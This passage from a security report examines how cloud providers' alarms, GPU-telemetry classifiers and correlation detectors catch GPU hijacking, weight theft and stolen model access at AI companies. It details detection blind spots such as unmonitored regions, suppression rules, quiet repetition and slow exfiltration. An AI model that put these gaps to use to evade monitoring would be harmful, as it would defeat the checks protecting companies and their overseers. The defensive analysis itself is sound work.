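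Which cases come to light also depends on luck. Google learned of Ding's start-up through a conference. The US Air Force discovered a breach of Cloud One, its cloud computing platform, while trying to upgrade the system, according to *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Without the upgrade, the breach might have stayed hidden for longer. At the end of November, the extent of the breach, the identity of the attackers and what data, if any, they had stolen were still unknown, according to *Air Force Cloud One Breach* (Paganini, 2026).

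Victims also differ in how much they publish. The Commission had a legal duty to notify CERT-EU, which chose to publish a detailed account. CERT-EU cites a report in The Register that the Trivy compromise infected about 1,000 cloud environments. Some of those victims may have lost nothing, but very few have published a timeline like the Commission's. Ding's case is unusually well documented because it went to court, whereas most companies would rather dismiss an employee quietly.

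The delays in the table run from five days to 19 months. They probably understate the delays for thefts in general, because a theft that nobody notices has no delay to record. Nobody can calculate a detector's recall from published cases either, because those cases leave out the missed thefts.

Case reports also leave out some successful defenses. A company that stops an upload after the first gigabyte has lost little and may have no duty to report it, so the thefts in which a volume alarm worked best are probably among those never made public.

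## Alarms that cloud providers run, and incident statistics

Cloud providers' alarms monitor the logs of far more customers than ever publish an account of a theft. AWS's documentation describes the records each alarm uses and, for some alarms, the innocent activity that triggers it. It doesn't give recall or precision, so a customer can work out what an alarm can detect but not how often it does.

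### What six GuardDuty alarms compute

GuardDuty, AWS's detection service, starts reading CloudTrail management events, flow logs and DNS queries as soon as a customer switches it on (AWS, *GuardDuty foundational data sources*). It uses its own copy of these records, so it works even if the customer has never set up flow logs.

GuardDuty's mining alarm compares the addresses in flow logs and the domain names in DNS queries with a list of those associated with cryptocurrency. It can work from the first day because it needs no prior data about the customer. GuardDuty's lists of bad addresses come from AWS's own research and from security companies such as Proofpoint and CrowdStrike, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty FAQs*.

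AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* warns that a machine the customer uses for blockchain work can set off a false alarm. Such machines are probably rare, because AWS requires written approval for mining on its service. But the alarm also covers other cryptocurrency activity, so a payments company that handles bitcoin could set it off without mining. AWS advises these customers to suppress the alarm for the machine's ID. A replacement machine has a new ID, so it needs a new suppression rule.

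GuardDuty also checks CloudTrail management events for commands that a principal doesn't usually run. A machine-learning model assesses every request in the account by who made it, the command, the location, the owner of the network, and the software that sent it. In an example from AWS, a user listed databases, which they didn't normally do, from a network that was unusual for them and for everyone else in the account.

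AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* assigns each command a severity based on the stage of an attack it usually belongs to. Unusual commands that list or describe resources are low severity, attempts to gain more permissions are medium, and commands that collect or damage data are high. This order is reasonable, but it gives the earliest traces of an attack the lowest severity. A team that responds only to high-severity alarms will ignore an intruder who is still looking around, when a response would save the most money.

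AWS's description of this alarm doesn't specify a learning period or list innocent causes. One obvious innocent cause is a new project, since an engineer who starts using a new service will run commands they haven't run before. AWS labels past behaviour as frequent, infrequent or rare, with rare meaning less than once a month, so the model presumably needs several weeks of history to use all three labels. For a separate alarm on database logins, AWS's *GuardDuty RDS Protection* gives a learning period of up to two weeks. AWS's best-practice guide, *Amazon GuardDuty*, recommends using the 30-day free trial to learn what is normal.

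GuardDuty doesn't examine anything that happened before the customer enabled it. If an intruder is already in the account by then, their commands may become part of the baseline.

A third alarm covers the misuse of a machine's credential, as in the September 2025 case where somebody used a web server's credential to sign in through Chrome. One version goes off when the credential is used from an IP address outside AWS, and another when it is used from a different AWS account. Both use CloudTrail management events, plus records of individual file operations if GuardDuty has access to them. The alarm compares the machine's location with the caller's, so it shouldn't need weeks of history.

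AWS does list innocent causes for this alarm, the same ones described earlier: shared company gateways and authorised users who copy a credential to another computer.

If activity from an outside address continues after the alarm goes off, GuardDuty starts to treat it as expected and stops raising the alarm for that address. This spares a company with an unusual network from the same false alarm every day, but it also stops the alarms about a thief who keeps using a stolen credential from the same address. AWS says GuardDuty re-evaluates what it has learned as behaviour changes, but doesn't say how much repetition makes an address normal. If the alarms stop, a team therefore shouldn't assume they were false.

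The alarm for unusual traffic volume uses flow logs and goes off when a machine sends much more data to a remote address than it has sent there before. AWS rates it medium and publishes no threshold, time window or learning period, so outsiders can't tell whether it adds up slow transfers over time, as a cumulative sum does. AWS's description also doesn't cover how the alarm handles a machine that started an hour ago and has no history with any address, and GPU machines are often that new. Delivering a finished model to a new customer also fits the description of what sets off the alarm.

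GuardDuty uses CloudTrail's data events for S3, AWS's main storage service, to detect unusual reads of stored files. AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types* lists the alarm's factors as the user, the location, the command, the storage container and the number of requests. The alarm compares three request counts from the last 24 hours with the baseline: requests by the user to the container, by the user to all containers, and by all users to the container.

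These counts measure requests, not gigabytes. A training job that reads a million small images makes at least a million requests, while a program can fetch a very large file in comparatively few. The count may therefore be high for ordinary training and low when someone steals model weights. The checks on who is reading and from where are likely to be more useful for detecting weight theft.

GuardDuty has a separate alarm for unusual commands that make AWS itself copy data, such as taking a snapshot of a disk or replicating a storage container. The copied data may not pass through the victim's machines, so the traffic alarm could miss it. CloudTrail records these commands by default because they are management events.

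GuardDuty also links events that mean little separately. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection*, the service looks for sequences of these weak signals and its own earlier alarms within a rolling 24-hour window. For example, an attacker might take over a machine, gain new permissions and then move data out of storage. AWS's *GuardDuty attack sequence finding types* lists five kinds of sequence, all rated critical. One covers groups of machines that share a template, a role or an auto scaling group, so it could help detect a thief who launches many identical machines.

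AWS says that several suspicious events together give higher confidence. But the method for linking them is proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether it accounts for events with a common innocent cause, such as a new project.

The 24-hour window is much better for detecting mining, which starts within minutes, than slow data theft. Five days passed between the theft of the European Commission's key and the first alerts, and sending a terabyte at 10 megabits per second takes about nine days. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection now supports Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS* (2025) announced linked alarms for groups of EC2 machines in December, a month after the mining campaign described earlier began, so the first victims probably had to rely on separate alarms.

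### Google and Microsoft equivalents

Google's closest service is Event Threat Detection. Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* describes the same mix of known bad indicators, machine learning and profiles built over a sliding time window. Microsoft divides the work among three services. Defender for Cloud monitors machines and storage, Entra ID Protection assesses logins, and Sentinel collects and links logs from many sources.

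Google's VM Threat Detection looks for cryptocurrency-mining software by scanning a running machine's memory from outside, and it needs neither a network address nor a sensor on the host. It scans a thief's newly launched machine the same way as any other. Only Google Cloud's Premium and Enterprise tiers include the alarm that combines several signs of mining.

Google's alarms for BigQuery, its data analysis service, also differ from AWS's storage alarm. The main exfiltration alarm covers tables copied outside the organisation, and two others cover data sent to Google Drive and data moved to a public resource. These alarms use the ownership of the destination, which was the best trace in Linwei Ding's case. But they cover database tables, and model weights are usually ordinary files.

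The table matches each GuardDuty alarm with its nearest equivalents and with a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each attack method a number. The matches are approximate.

| GuardDuty alarm | Google Cloud | Microsoft | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mining address | VM Threat Detection's mining alarms | Defender for Cloud: digital currency mining | Compute Hijacking (T1496.001) |
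| Unusual commands | Event Threat Detection: new API method | Defender for Cloud: suspicious management commands | Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) |
| Machine credential used elsewhere | Event Threat Detection: new geography | Entra ID Protection: suspicious application sign-ins | Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) |
| Unusual traffic volume | Custom rule on flow logs | Sentinel: excessive data transfer | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048) |
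| Unusual storage reads | BigQuery exfiltration alarms | Defender for Cloud: unusual amount of data extracted | Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) |
| Linked attack sequence | Correlated Threats | Sentinel's Fusion | Several |

AWS includes its own ATT&CK mapping in each linked alarm. A team can use the technique numbers to compare products from different companies and find techniques that none of its alarms cover. The numbers don't make an alarm more likely to be real, because an engineer's legitimate read of a large dataset gets the same T1530 label as theft.

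### Blind spots

GuardDuty analyses its own copy of the logs and then discards it, without ever giving the customer access. CloudTrail doesn't keep data events by default, so a team can receive an alarm about unusual storage reads and have no record of which files the principal read. Similarly, a team can receive a traffic alarm in an account without flow logs and have no record of the traffic. GuardDuty keeps the alarms themselves for 90 days. Ding's uploads went unnoticed for 19 months, so investigators in a similar case would find only the most recent alarms unless the company had stored copies elsewhere.

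Some alarms are also off in accounts whose owners may assume they are on. The alarm for storage reads is part of an option called S3 Protection, which is on by default when somebody enables GuardDuty directly. If a company adds the account through its central organisation, the company's settings determine whether S3 Protection is on. Without it, GuardDuty can detect that somebody has opened a storage container to too many people, but it can't detect any data theft that follows.

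Even with S3 Protection on, GuardDuty does not monitor reads by people who haven't logged in. AWS's *Amazon S3 Protection in Amazon GuardDuty* explains that such reads are possible only if the file is public. The intruder in the Sysdig case found the first access key in public storage, so this alarm would not have covered an anonymous download of it.

The network records also have gaps. The alarms that rely on flow logs don't cover IPv6 traffic, which uses the newer system of internet addresses. GuardDuty also gets no DNS records from machines that use another company's resolver, or the customer's own, instead of AWS's.

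A more serious gap for GPU theft is that customers have to enable GuardDuty separately in each region. AWS recommends doing so even in regions they don't use. GuardDuty does copy login and permission events to every region where it is on. If it is on only in the home region, it would therefore receive the event when an intruder creates an administrator account, but not when that account launches GPU machines in another region. A launch alarm would also be most precise in an unused region, since nobody has a good reason to start a machine there.

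Suppression rules create a detection gap that grows over time. A team tired of false alarms from a shared gateway will suppress them, as AWS advises. But alarms that link findings into an attack sequence leave out suppressed findings, so a broad rule can remove one step of a real attack from the sequence. Limiting the rule to one gateway address avoids most of this problem.

None of these services covers a cluster in a company's own building or at a specialised GPU rental company unless the customer sends the cluster's logs to the service. AI companies use both kinds of cluster, and these may hold the largest models. The rental company may have its own alarms, but a customer with three providers will have three separate baselines of normal activity and no automatic way to track a theft that moves between them.

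The mining alarms don't help against a thief who trains or runs a model, as the setup script in the Sysdig case illustrates. GuardDuty might still detect the commands that launched the machine.

AWS has added alarms for stolen access to hosted models, which a thief can use without launching a machine. *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes one that goes off when a principal calls a model it has never used, or calls from a new address or with new software. Another goes off when the number of input and output tokens differs from past averages and there are other unusual signals. If the average is per call, someone reselling stolen access to customers who write ordinary prompts might not exceed it, however many calls those customers make.

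AWS rates both alarms as low severity by default. That rating makes sense when a researcher is trying a new model, but one victim of this kind of theft lost nearly $1 million in under eight hours. A company that doesn't use hosted models should raise the priority of these alarms.

### Limits that make an alarm more precise

A company can improve the precision of its launch alarms more by restricting launches than by adjusting the detector. In the earlier example, one alarm in about 54 was real because legitimate launches outnumbered unauthorised ones by 5,000 to one, and rules that forbid most kinds of launch change that ratio.

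On AWS, an organisation's central administrators can set service control policies, which block specified commands in the accounts they cover. A policy can restrict launches to approved regions or machine types. Google Cloud and Azure have similar policies. A user with full administrator rights in one account can't remove a policy set by the central administrators, so the ban would hold against an intruder like the one in the mining campaign. The policies don't apply in AWS's management account, where the administrators set them, so companies shouldn't run ordinary work there.

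A ban also makes an ambiguous event clearer. Suppose a company allows GPU machines in only two regions, and in a year engineers forget this 20 times and thieves run into the ban twice. Two of the 22 alarms will be real, and none of the blocked attempts will have cost the company anything. Engineers tend to stop after the first refusal and ask for access, whereas the intruder in the Sysdig case tried one role after another.

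The drawback is that researchers can no longer follow AWS's advice to try another region when GPUs are scarce, so the company needs a quick way to approve exceptions. Each approval then serves as a record that a later launch was legitimate.

Quotas limit the loss where the company does allow GPUs. Suppose a team normally runs four p5.48xlarge machines, which use 768 vCPUs in total (192 each). If its quota is 5,000 vCPUs, a thief can add 22 more machines, costing about $1,200 an hour in total. If the quota is 960, the thief can add only one, and the team's own next launch will fail, which somebody will notice. GuardDuty's alarms for unusual behaviour also list failed commands, including those blocked by the account's machine limit.

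Companies can apply the same approach to hosted models. AWS suggests a policy that denies model calls everywhere the company doesn't need them.

Budget alerts are a weaker protection because they depend on billing data that can be a day old. In 24 hours, eight p5.48xlarge machines would cost about $10,600 on demand. The thief who made 500,000 calls to hosted models could have finished before the first alert. AWS budgets can automatically apply a restrictive policy when spending passes a threshold. This helps against mining that would otherwise run for weeks, but the policy can't take effect until the charges appear.

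Teams can safely test launch alarms with Stratus Red Team, a tool that Datadog Security Labs recommends and that deliberately attempts an unusual launch. Datadog also sells a rule that sends an alert when a customer uses a machine type for the first time. That rule would suit a company with a short list of approved types, but at an AI company every new generation of GPU would trigger it.

### What providers can see across customers

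As the Automated Libra case showed, only a provider can compare different customers' accounts. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* reports that AWS engineers first identified the November 2025 campaign because the same techniques appeared in several customers' accounts. A new project could explain an unusual sequence of commands in one account, but it almost certainly wouldn't explain the same sequence, with the same packaged program, at ten unrelated companies.

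That program had over 100,000 downloads before it was removed from a public library. There were probably far fewer victims, because one attack could produce many downloads. If an attack created 50 clusters with ten copies of the program each, it could account for 500 downloads, and 200 such attacks would reach 100,000.

AWS GuardDuty also has an alarm for keys that are probably stolen. AWS's threat researchers identify these keys, partly from how they are being used. The alarm includes the commands made with the key, their times and the source address. Without it, a customer whose key turned up in someone else's investigation would learn of it later.

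Cloud providers don't know what their customers intend. A provider can recognise 1,000 identical machines but can't tell whether the customer's head of research approved them. It can reasonably stop a free trial that mines cryptocurrency, but suspending an AI company's largest training run because of an unusual launch would be extremely expensive if the launch was legitimate.

Rules that require providers to identify their customers would help mainly against false accounts. In January 2021, the US president ordered the Commerce Department to write such rules for foreign customers of cloud services. The department's January 2024 proposal would require providers to collect and verify customers' names, addresses, contact details and means of payment, even for free trials, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

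In January 2025 President Trump revoked the separate order that the reporting requirement was based on. The 2021 order stayed in force, but the department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025, so the proposal did not bind any provider.

Such a rule would probably have slowed Automated Libra's mass creation of accounts. It would have been less useful against Charles Parks, an American who deceived providers about how he planned to use the machines. It would not stop someone from using a stolen login, because the provider has already identified the account's owner.

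### How often intrusions lead to mining or data theft

Published statistics cover only the intrusions that a particular company discovered or investigated. In November 2021, Google reported that intruders had used 86 per cent of 50 recently compromised Google Cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. This is good evidence that mining was common among the intrusions Google noticed, but mining is unusually easy for providers to detect, so their samples will overrepresent it. Few of those intrusions began with a leaked key, so the figure doesn't measure what thieves do with stolen credentials.

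Incident responders have the opposite bias, because companies hire them more often for data theft and ransom demands than for inflated bills. Google's Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that attackers used stolen credentials to get in in 35 per cent of the cloud intrusions it investigated in 2024 where it could identify the entry method. Only phishing was more common, at 39 per cent, and it often ends with a stolen login too.

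Combining these figures would not give the probability that a stolen key leads to mining or data theft, because both counts start from discovered intrusions and work backwards. To calculate it, a researcher would need to start with a set of stolen keys and track what happened to each, including those that thieves never used. A provider that monitors leaked keys could come close to doing this.

Reported losses vary just as widely. AWS puts the cost increase from unauthorised mining at hundreds to thousands of dollars, while losses in Google's cases of stolen model access reached $1 million. Neither figure is an average, since AWS's is a general description and Google's comes from a selection of the worst cases. AWS also says that its recommended protections cut detection times from days or weeks to minutes, but it gives no sample or method, and it sells several of the products it recommends.

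### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Across all of Mandiant's investigations in 2024, intruders had been inside the victim's systems for a median of 11 days when the victim found out. The median was 10 days when the victim's own staff discovered the intrusion, 26 days when an outside organisation reported it, and 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note.

An intruder who goes unnoticed for the median 11 days could send about 1.2 TB at 10 megabits per second, the slowest rate considered earlier. That is enough to take a whole 1 TB model. Mining on one p5.48xlarge machine for the same period would add about $14,500 to the bill.

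The sample covers all kinds of networks, not only clouds, and includes only organisations that discovered an intrusion and could afford to hire Mandiant. Ransom notes shorten the median even if detection has not improved. Like the published cases, the sample leaves out intruders whom nobody discovers. Mandiant sells help with intrusions, so it gains when companies worry about them.

### How many long-lived keys remain

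Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* report for 2024 found that 60 per cent of AWS users, 62 per cent of Google Cloud service accounts and 46 per cent of applications in Microsoft's login system had access keys more than a year old. The figures come from Datadog's own customers, who pay for monitoring and so may be more careful than average. Datadog also sells tools that find such keys, so it has a reason to stress the problem, although counting keys requires less judgement than estimating losses.

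Given these numbers, a long-lived key in active use isn't necessarily a sign of theft. An alarm on the use of such keys may be very precise at a company that has nearly eliminated them. If most users still have one, the alarm will go off constantly, and the company would do better to remove the keys first.

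## Experiments on recognising what a GPU is being used for

Most of the providers' alarms depend on a launch, a command or a network address. Somebody who diverts a GPU that is already running may produce none of these, but the work still changes the GPU's power draw, temperature and memory use. Researchers have tested whether they can use such readings to distinguish training from mining and from serving (running a finished model to answer users' requests).

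### What the readings measure

Nvidia supplies a standard software library for reading its GPUs' sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of its machine. Collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the GPU, and they contain none of the user's data or code. Measuring traffic between machines also requires counters from the network.

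A training job repeats one step thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, calculates how each parameter should change, and updates the parameters. When many GPUs train one model, they calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls together. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, the power draw of large clusters may fall by 80 to 95 per cent within a fraction of a second. These drops happen every few seconds at the end of a step, and every few minutes for a checkpoint or a fault.

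The rhythm is much fainter on one GPU, which has no others to wait for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that it changed the power draw of a single A100, an older Nvidia model, by only about 0.4 per cent. A small unapproved job is therefore harder to recognise this way than the huge training runs that a company already knows about.

The load from serving a model tends to come in bursts because it depends on when users send requests. For each request, the GPU first processes the prompt, which takes a lot of computation, and then generates the answer token by token, which depends more on memory speed. Serving requires very little data exchange between separate groups of GPUs, unlike large-scale training, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

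A mining program fetches a short task, calculates for a long time and sends back a short answer, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *CryptoGuard*. Its load should be steady and its traffic small, at least when it runs at full speed.

These patterns overlap. A service that works through a long backlog, such as an overnight evaluation, can be as regular as training. Rahman and Tajdari also ran 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of GPU, and in about a third of them the amount of calculation per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training. A single reading of how hard a GPU is working therefore isn't enough to identify training, and a classifier has to follow the readings over time.

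### Telling training from serving

An early public test, Tang, Chen and colleagues' *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), used 3,430 labelled jobs from a research cluster. The task was to identify, from 60 seconds of seven GPU readings, which of 26 neural networks a job was training. The best method, a random forest, was right 93 per cent of the time. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings.

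Accuracy was at most 83 per cent when the 60 seconds came from the start of the job, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data in a similar way. That is a drawback for security, where an early alarm is most useful. Every job in the dataset was a training job, so the result does not show whether serving or mining can be recognised.

Rahman and Tajdari's experiment addresses the question much more directly. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models: 867 of training, 352 of serving, and 185 of other work such as scientific computing, video rendering and mining. They disguised almost half of the training runs as something else. A random forest using 30 seconds of readings at a time distinguished training from all other uses with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else.

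No run used more than eight GPUs. The tests also left out services that answer many users at once, which is how companies normally serve models to customers.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one GPU instead of relying on the GPU's own readings, and sampled the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training was most recognisable by its parameter updates, which cause a brief dip in power. They ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete update, but in real use a five-second recording of a job with longer steps might miss it.

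### Recognising mining

The evidence on mining is weaker. Rahman and Tajdari included 36 mining runs but grouped them with all the other non-training work, so their headline accuracy doesn't measure how well GPU readings can be used to detect mining.

Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, compared six activities on one type of GPU. Their simulated miner sent 41 kilobytes a second from the GPU to the rest of the machine, against 627 for serving, which fits the expected pattern. But the simulation ran the same calculation as their training test, not a real mining program, yet the GPU reported 0 per cent processor use and drew a quarter as much power as in that test. They interpret this combination as characteristic of mining, but the simulated miner may not have been running properly.

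Park and colleagues tested 123 samples of real mining malware. They monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, rather than GPU readings. The two stages of their detector had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 96 and 92 per cent. Their method needs a host sensor, which a machine launched by a thief may not have.

Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, knew of no public dataset of mining in the cloud, so they tested six standard methods on two datasets of other attacks. In one, where attacks made up about 3 per cent of the test data, five of the methods found 97 per cent of the attacks, but 57 per cent of their alarms were false. Their overall F1 was still about 97 per cent. An earlier version of the test had produced almost perfect accuracy, mainly because the attacks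 came in consecutive blocks and could be identified by their timestamps.

Neither dataset contains GPU readings, so these figures aren't estimates for GPU mining, but they are a reason to check the test data behind any near-perfect result.

### Familiar and unfamiliar programs

A security team can't collect examples of every program a thief might run. The table therefore separates results on familiar work from results on work missing from the classifier's training data.

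| Experiment | Familiar work | Unfamiliar work |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 93% | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% | 97.6% on ordinary programs; 43% on the hardest disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Not reported | 97% on other AI models |
| Chakravorty and Elsayed, second dataset | Over 99.5% | 77–80% on a test set with new types of attack |

Rahman and Tajdari's results on ordinary programs are encouraging. Their classifier was at least 99.4 per cent accurate even on GPU models missing from its training data. But a classifier trained on a single GPU model could be much less accurate on others, especially if it was trained on a consumer GPU and then used on one made for data centres.

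A later experiment gives less reason for confidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. The one built to resist disguises caught hidden training that the other missed, but it also labelled all the prompt-reading in Kimpson's recordings as training. Every request to a language model involves prompt-reading, so this classifier would constantly raise false alarms on a busy service. Kimpson used different recording equipment and a different model from the original experiment, which may explain some of the failure, but the equipment and model would also differ in a real data centre.

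### What happens at realistic base rates

Training made up more than half of Rahman and Tajdari's data, which helped their classifier reach a precision of 97 per cent. In a cluster meant only for serving, hidden training would be rare. If it occurred in one 30-second window out of 5,000, precision would fall to 0.6 per cent at the same recall and false-positive rate. A GPU that served customers all day would set off about 88 false alarms across its 2,880 windows.

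A team can wait for several suspicious windows in a row before raising an alarm. This removes isolated errors but not repeated ones, and a serving program that resembles training will probably keep resembling it all day.

Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data to test a power meter covering a whole data centre. The meter detected at least 96 per cent of large, undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute window, or about three false alarms a day. Combining each day's windows cut this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

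However, their simulated training run took nine-tenths of the data centre's computing load, and they treated several smaller training jobs as normal background. The method could reveal that a data centre supposedly used for serving models is secretly training a large one, but it isn't designed to find an employee's small side project in a data centre that trains models every day.

### The kind of work and who authorised it

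Even a perfect classifier would identify only the kind of work a GPU is doing, not whether it is authorised. Authorisation depends on who ordered the work and whether they had permission, and neither affects the GPU's temperature or power draw. If a thief and an engineer run the same program on the same type of machine, the readings will look the same. The training script in the Sysdig case would also have looked like authorised training if it had worked. In serving, too, a company's chatbot and a stolen copy of its model can produce the same bursts of activity.

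Suppose half of a company's GPU jobs are approved training, and two jobs in 10,000 are unapproved training. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would label 98.9 per cent of the unapproved jobs as training, but also about 51 per cent of the legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, so the label would raise the probability that a job is unapproved from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 2,600. If all the legitimate jobs were training, the ratio would be 1 and the label would not help identify unapproved jobs.

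Kimpson's own detector comes closer to testing whether a GPU's work is permitted. The operator declares what the GPU will run, and the detector learns the electrical pattern of that work alone, then flags anything different. On a GPU declared for serving, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared use. The GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate during serving could still be as high as six an hour.

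An alarm from this detector means that the work is undeclared, not that it is training, and the detector flagged non-AI programs almost continuously. An exploratory version built from about four minutes of recorded serving flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days, so the recordings of approved work have to be thorough. Kimpson used one GPU and one small model, and a company with hundreds of changing programs would have far more to record.

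The approach fails where training is itself approved. Kimpson added training to the recordings of normal work, to imitate an operator who cheats while the recordings are made. Once training made up 7 per cent of the recordings, the detector missed every window of a separate run that fine-tuned a whole model. An AI company's recordings would contain training for legitimate reasons, with the same effect.

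GPU readings are therefore most useful when a machine has a narrow purpose. Training on a GPU reserved for serving is suspicious, and so is mining on any GPU in a company that doesn't mine. ROME mined on GPUs meant for training, so a reliable mining detector might have caught it, provided the mining changed the readings enough.

### Who can take these measurements

A customer who rents a GPU machine can usually collect Nvidia's readings and install a host sensor, but can't clamp a probe to the power cable. An intruder who controls the machine may be able to switch this collection off or send false readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that even high-end GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 have no built-in, tamper-evident record of how they have been used.

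The cloud provider controls the building and the network, so it could measure power and traffic from outside the customer's machine. It also knows, without opening the customer's files, how many GPUs the customer has rented, for how long, and how they are connected. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that customers who rent many GPUs joined by a high-speed network are much more likely to be planning large-scale training.

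The operator of a company's or university's own cluster can link the readings to individual jobs. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) used readings taken every second for 31 days from 756 GPUs at an academic cluster. It matched them with records from the scheduler, the program that assigns GPUs to jobs. With such data, an operator can look for a GPU that is busy even though the scheduler hasn't assigned it to any job. That deserves an alarm whatever the GPU is doing, and finding it doesn't require a classifier.

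An operator can also compare a job's stated purpose with its GPU readings, but simple thresholds won't always be enough. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, the guide to a research cluster's monitoring tool, puts training and large-scale serving in the same category. The scheduler's records can also mislead, because a job that a thief submits with a stolen login will appear under the employee's name.

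## Experiments on finding data theft among ordinary transfers

Data theft, like unapproved training, is hard to detect because it can look the same as legitimate work. A thief and an engineer can copy the same file with the same command, so a test of theft detectors is informative only if it includes many legitimate transfers that look like theft. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built such a test around a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems.

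The company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 23 services running on 166 machines. Its 35 types of logs capture about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, several of them data thefts. In one theft, a service reads 10 to 30 times as much data as usual. In another, an employee's personal job loads the checkpoint of the company's main AI model.

The look-alikes include nightly backups, launches of new services, and engineers using emergency access to repair a real fault. Each has a label, so Canale could trace false alarms to their causes. The main tests covered 36 simulated hours, and the detectors used the first 12 to learn what was normal. The results are averages over ten versions of the company, with about 52 attacks in each.

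Canale judged each detector by the share of attacks it found with at most ten false alarms a day, because analysts can read only so many alerts. This limit changed the ranking of the detectors. Without it, simple signatures, which are 29 fixed patterns that a program checks against one event at a time, found 73 per cent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, which would take 77 hours to read at one minute each. Within the limit, they found no attacks. Baselines of each user's and machine's behaviour found 56 per cent of the attacks with 317 false alarms a day, but only 7 per cent within the limit.

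### Weighting signals by rarity

The better detectors add up weak signals about the same user, device or service. Each of these has a risk score r between 0 and 1, and every new signal raises it:

new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

The weight w depends on how often the rule behind the signal fires:

w = s ÷ (1 + f ÷ 10)

Here s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times a day the rule fires anywhere in the company. If two signals both score 0.8 and each rule fires twice a day, each signal has a weight of 0.67, and together they raise the risk from zero to 0.89. If each rule fires 90 times a day, each weight is 0.08 and the risk reaches only 0.15. The detector raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, provided two different signals contributed or one has a weight of at least 0.5. The risk halves every six hours.

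A version that discounted common signals much less also found 62 per cent of attacks, but it raised 290 false alarms a day instead of 30. Within the budget, recall was 49 per cent with the stronger discount and 10 per cent with the weaker one.

The formula treats signals as independent, although a new project can set off several at once. Canale tested the effect of this assumption by simulating a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday. False alarms rose only from 30 to 35 a day, and recall within the budget fell from 49 to 44 per cent. These results are reassuring for a company with an occasional launch, but less so for an AI company where several teams start new projects every week.

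Rarity weighting also misses more attacks when legitimate work makes a useful signal common. In a simulation where employees installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the detector's recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70 to 5 per cent. Similarly, the rarity-weighted detector found only a third of the unauthorised checkpoint loads, whereas baselines without the weighting found at least 77 per cent but raised hundreds of false alarms a day. An AI company loads checkpoints constantly, so it shouldn't rely on a rule's rarity to protect its weights.

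Slow thefts are another weakness. When Canale lengthened the half-life of risk from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from about 10 to 120 a day, because harmless signals accumulated faster than evidence of attacks. Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks. For transfers, the cumulative sum described earlier could serve as that detector.

### Linking identities across systems

A single theft may leave one weak signal on an employee's laptop, another in the records of an administrator's tool, and a third on the machine that reads the data. If a detector scores these separately, none may reach the alert level. Canale's best detector therefore links users, devices and services that appear in the same events, and passes 40 per cent of each signal's weight to anything directly linked to it. Anything with more than 150 links passes nothing on, because a service that everybody uses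 would otherwise spread suspicion to the whole company.

Canale measured the value of the links by removing them while keeping the attacks and signals the same. The links raised recall within the budget from 62 to 81 per cent for the 121 attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems, but only from 63 to 66 per cent for the other 238 attacks.

The linked detector found 71 per cent of all attacks within the budget. For a fair comparison, Canale also tested rules maintained as a security team would maintain them, with exceptions for users and machines that had triggered them during legitimate work. These rules found 52 per cent, so the detector's gain over them was 19 percentage points, far smaller than its gain over raw signatures.

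The links also create more work. Analysts had to open 4.3 case files for each attack found, compared with 2.2 without them, because the same attack raised alerts about several users and machines. The method also needs good records of who owns which device. When Canale withheld the list of devices from a detector that combined signals without the wider links, the detector's false alarms rose by 64 per cent, because it then counted an employee and their laptop as two suspects.

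Linking might have helped in the Sysdig case, with its 19 principals, if the victim's records had shown which sessions belonged together.

### Bulk reads and nightly backups

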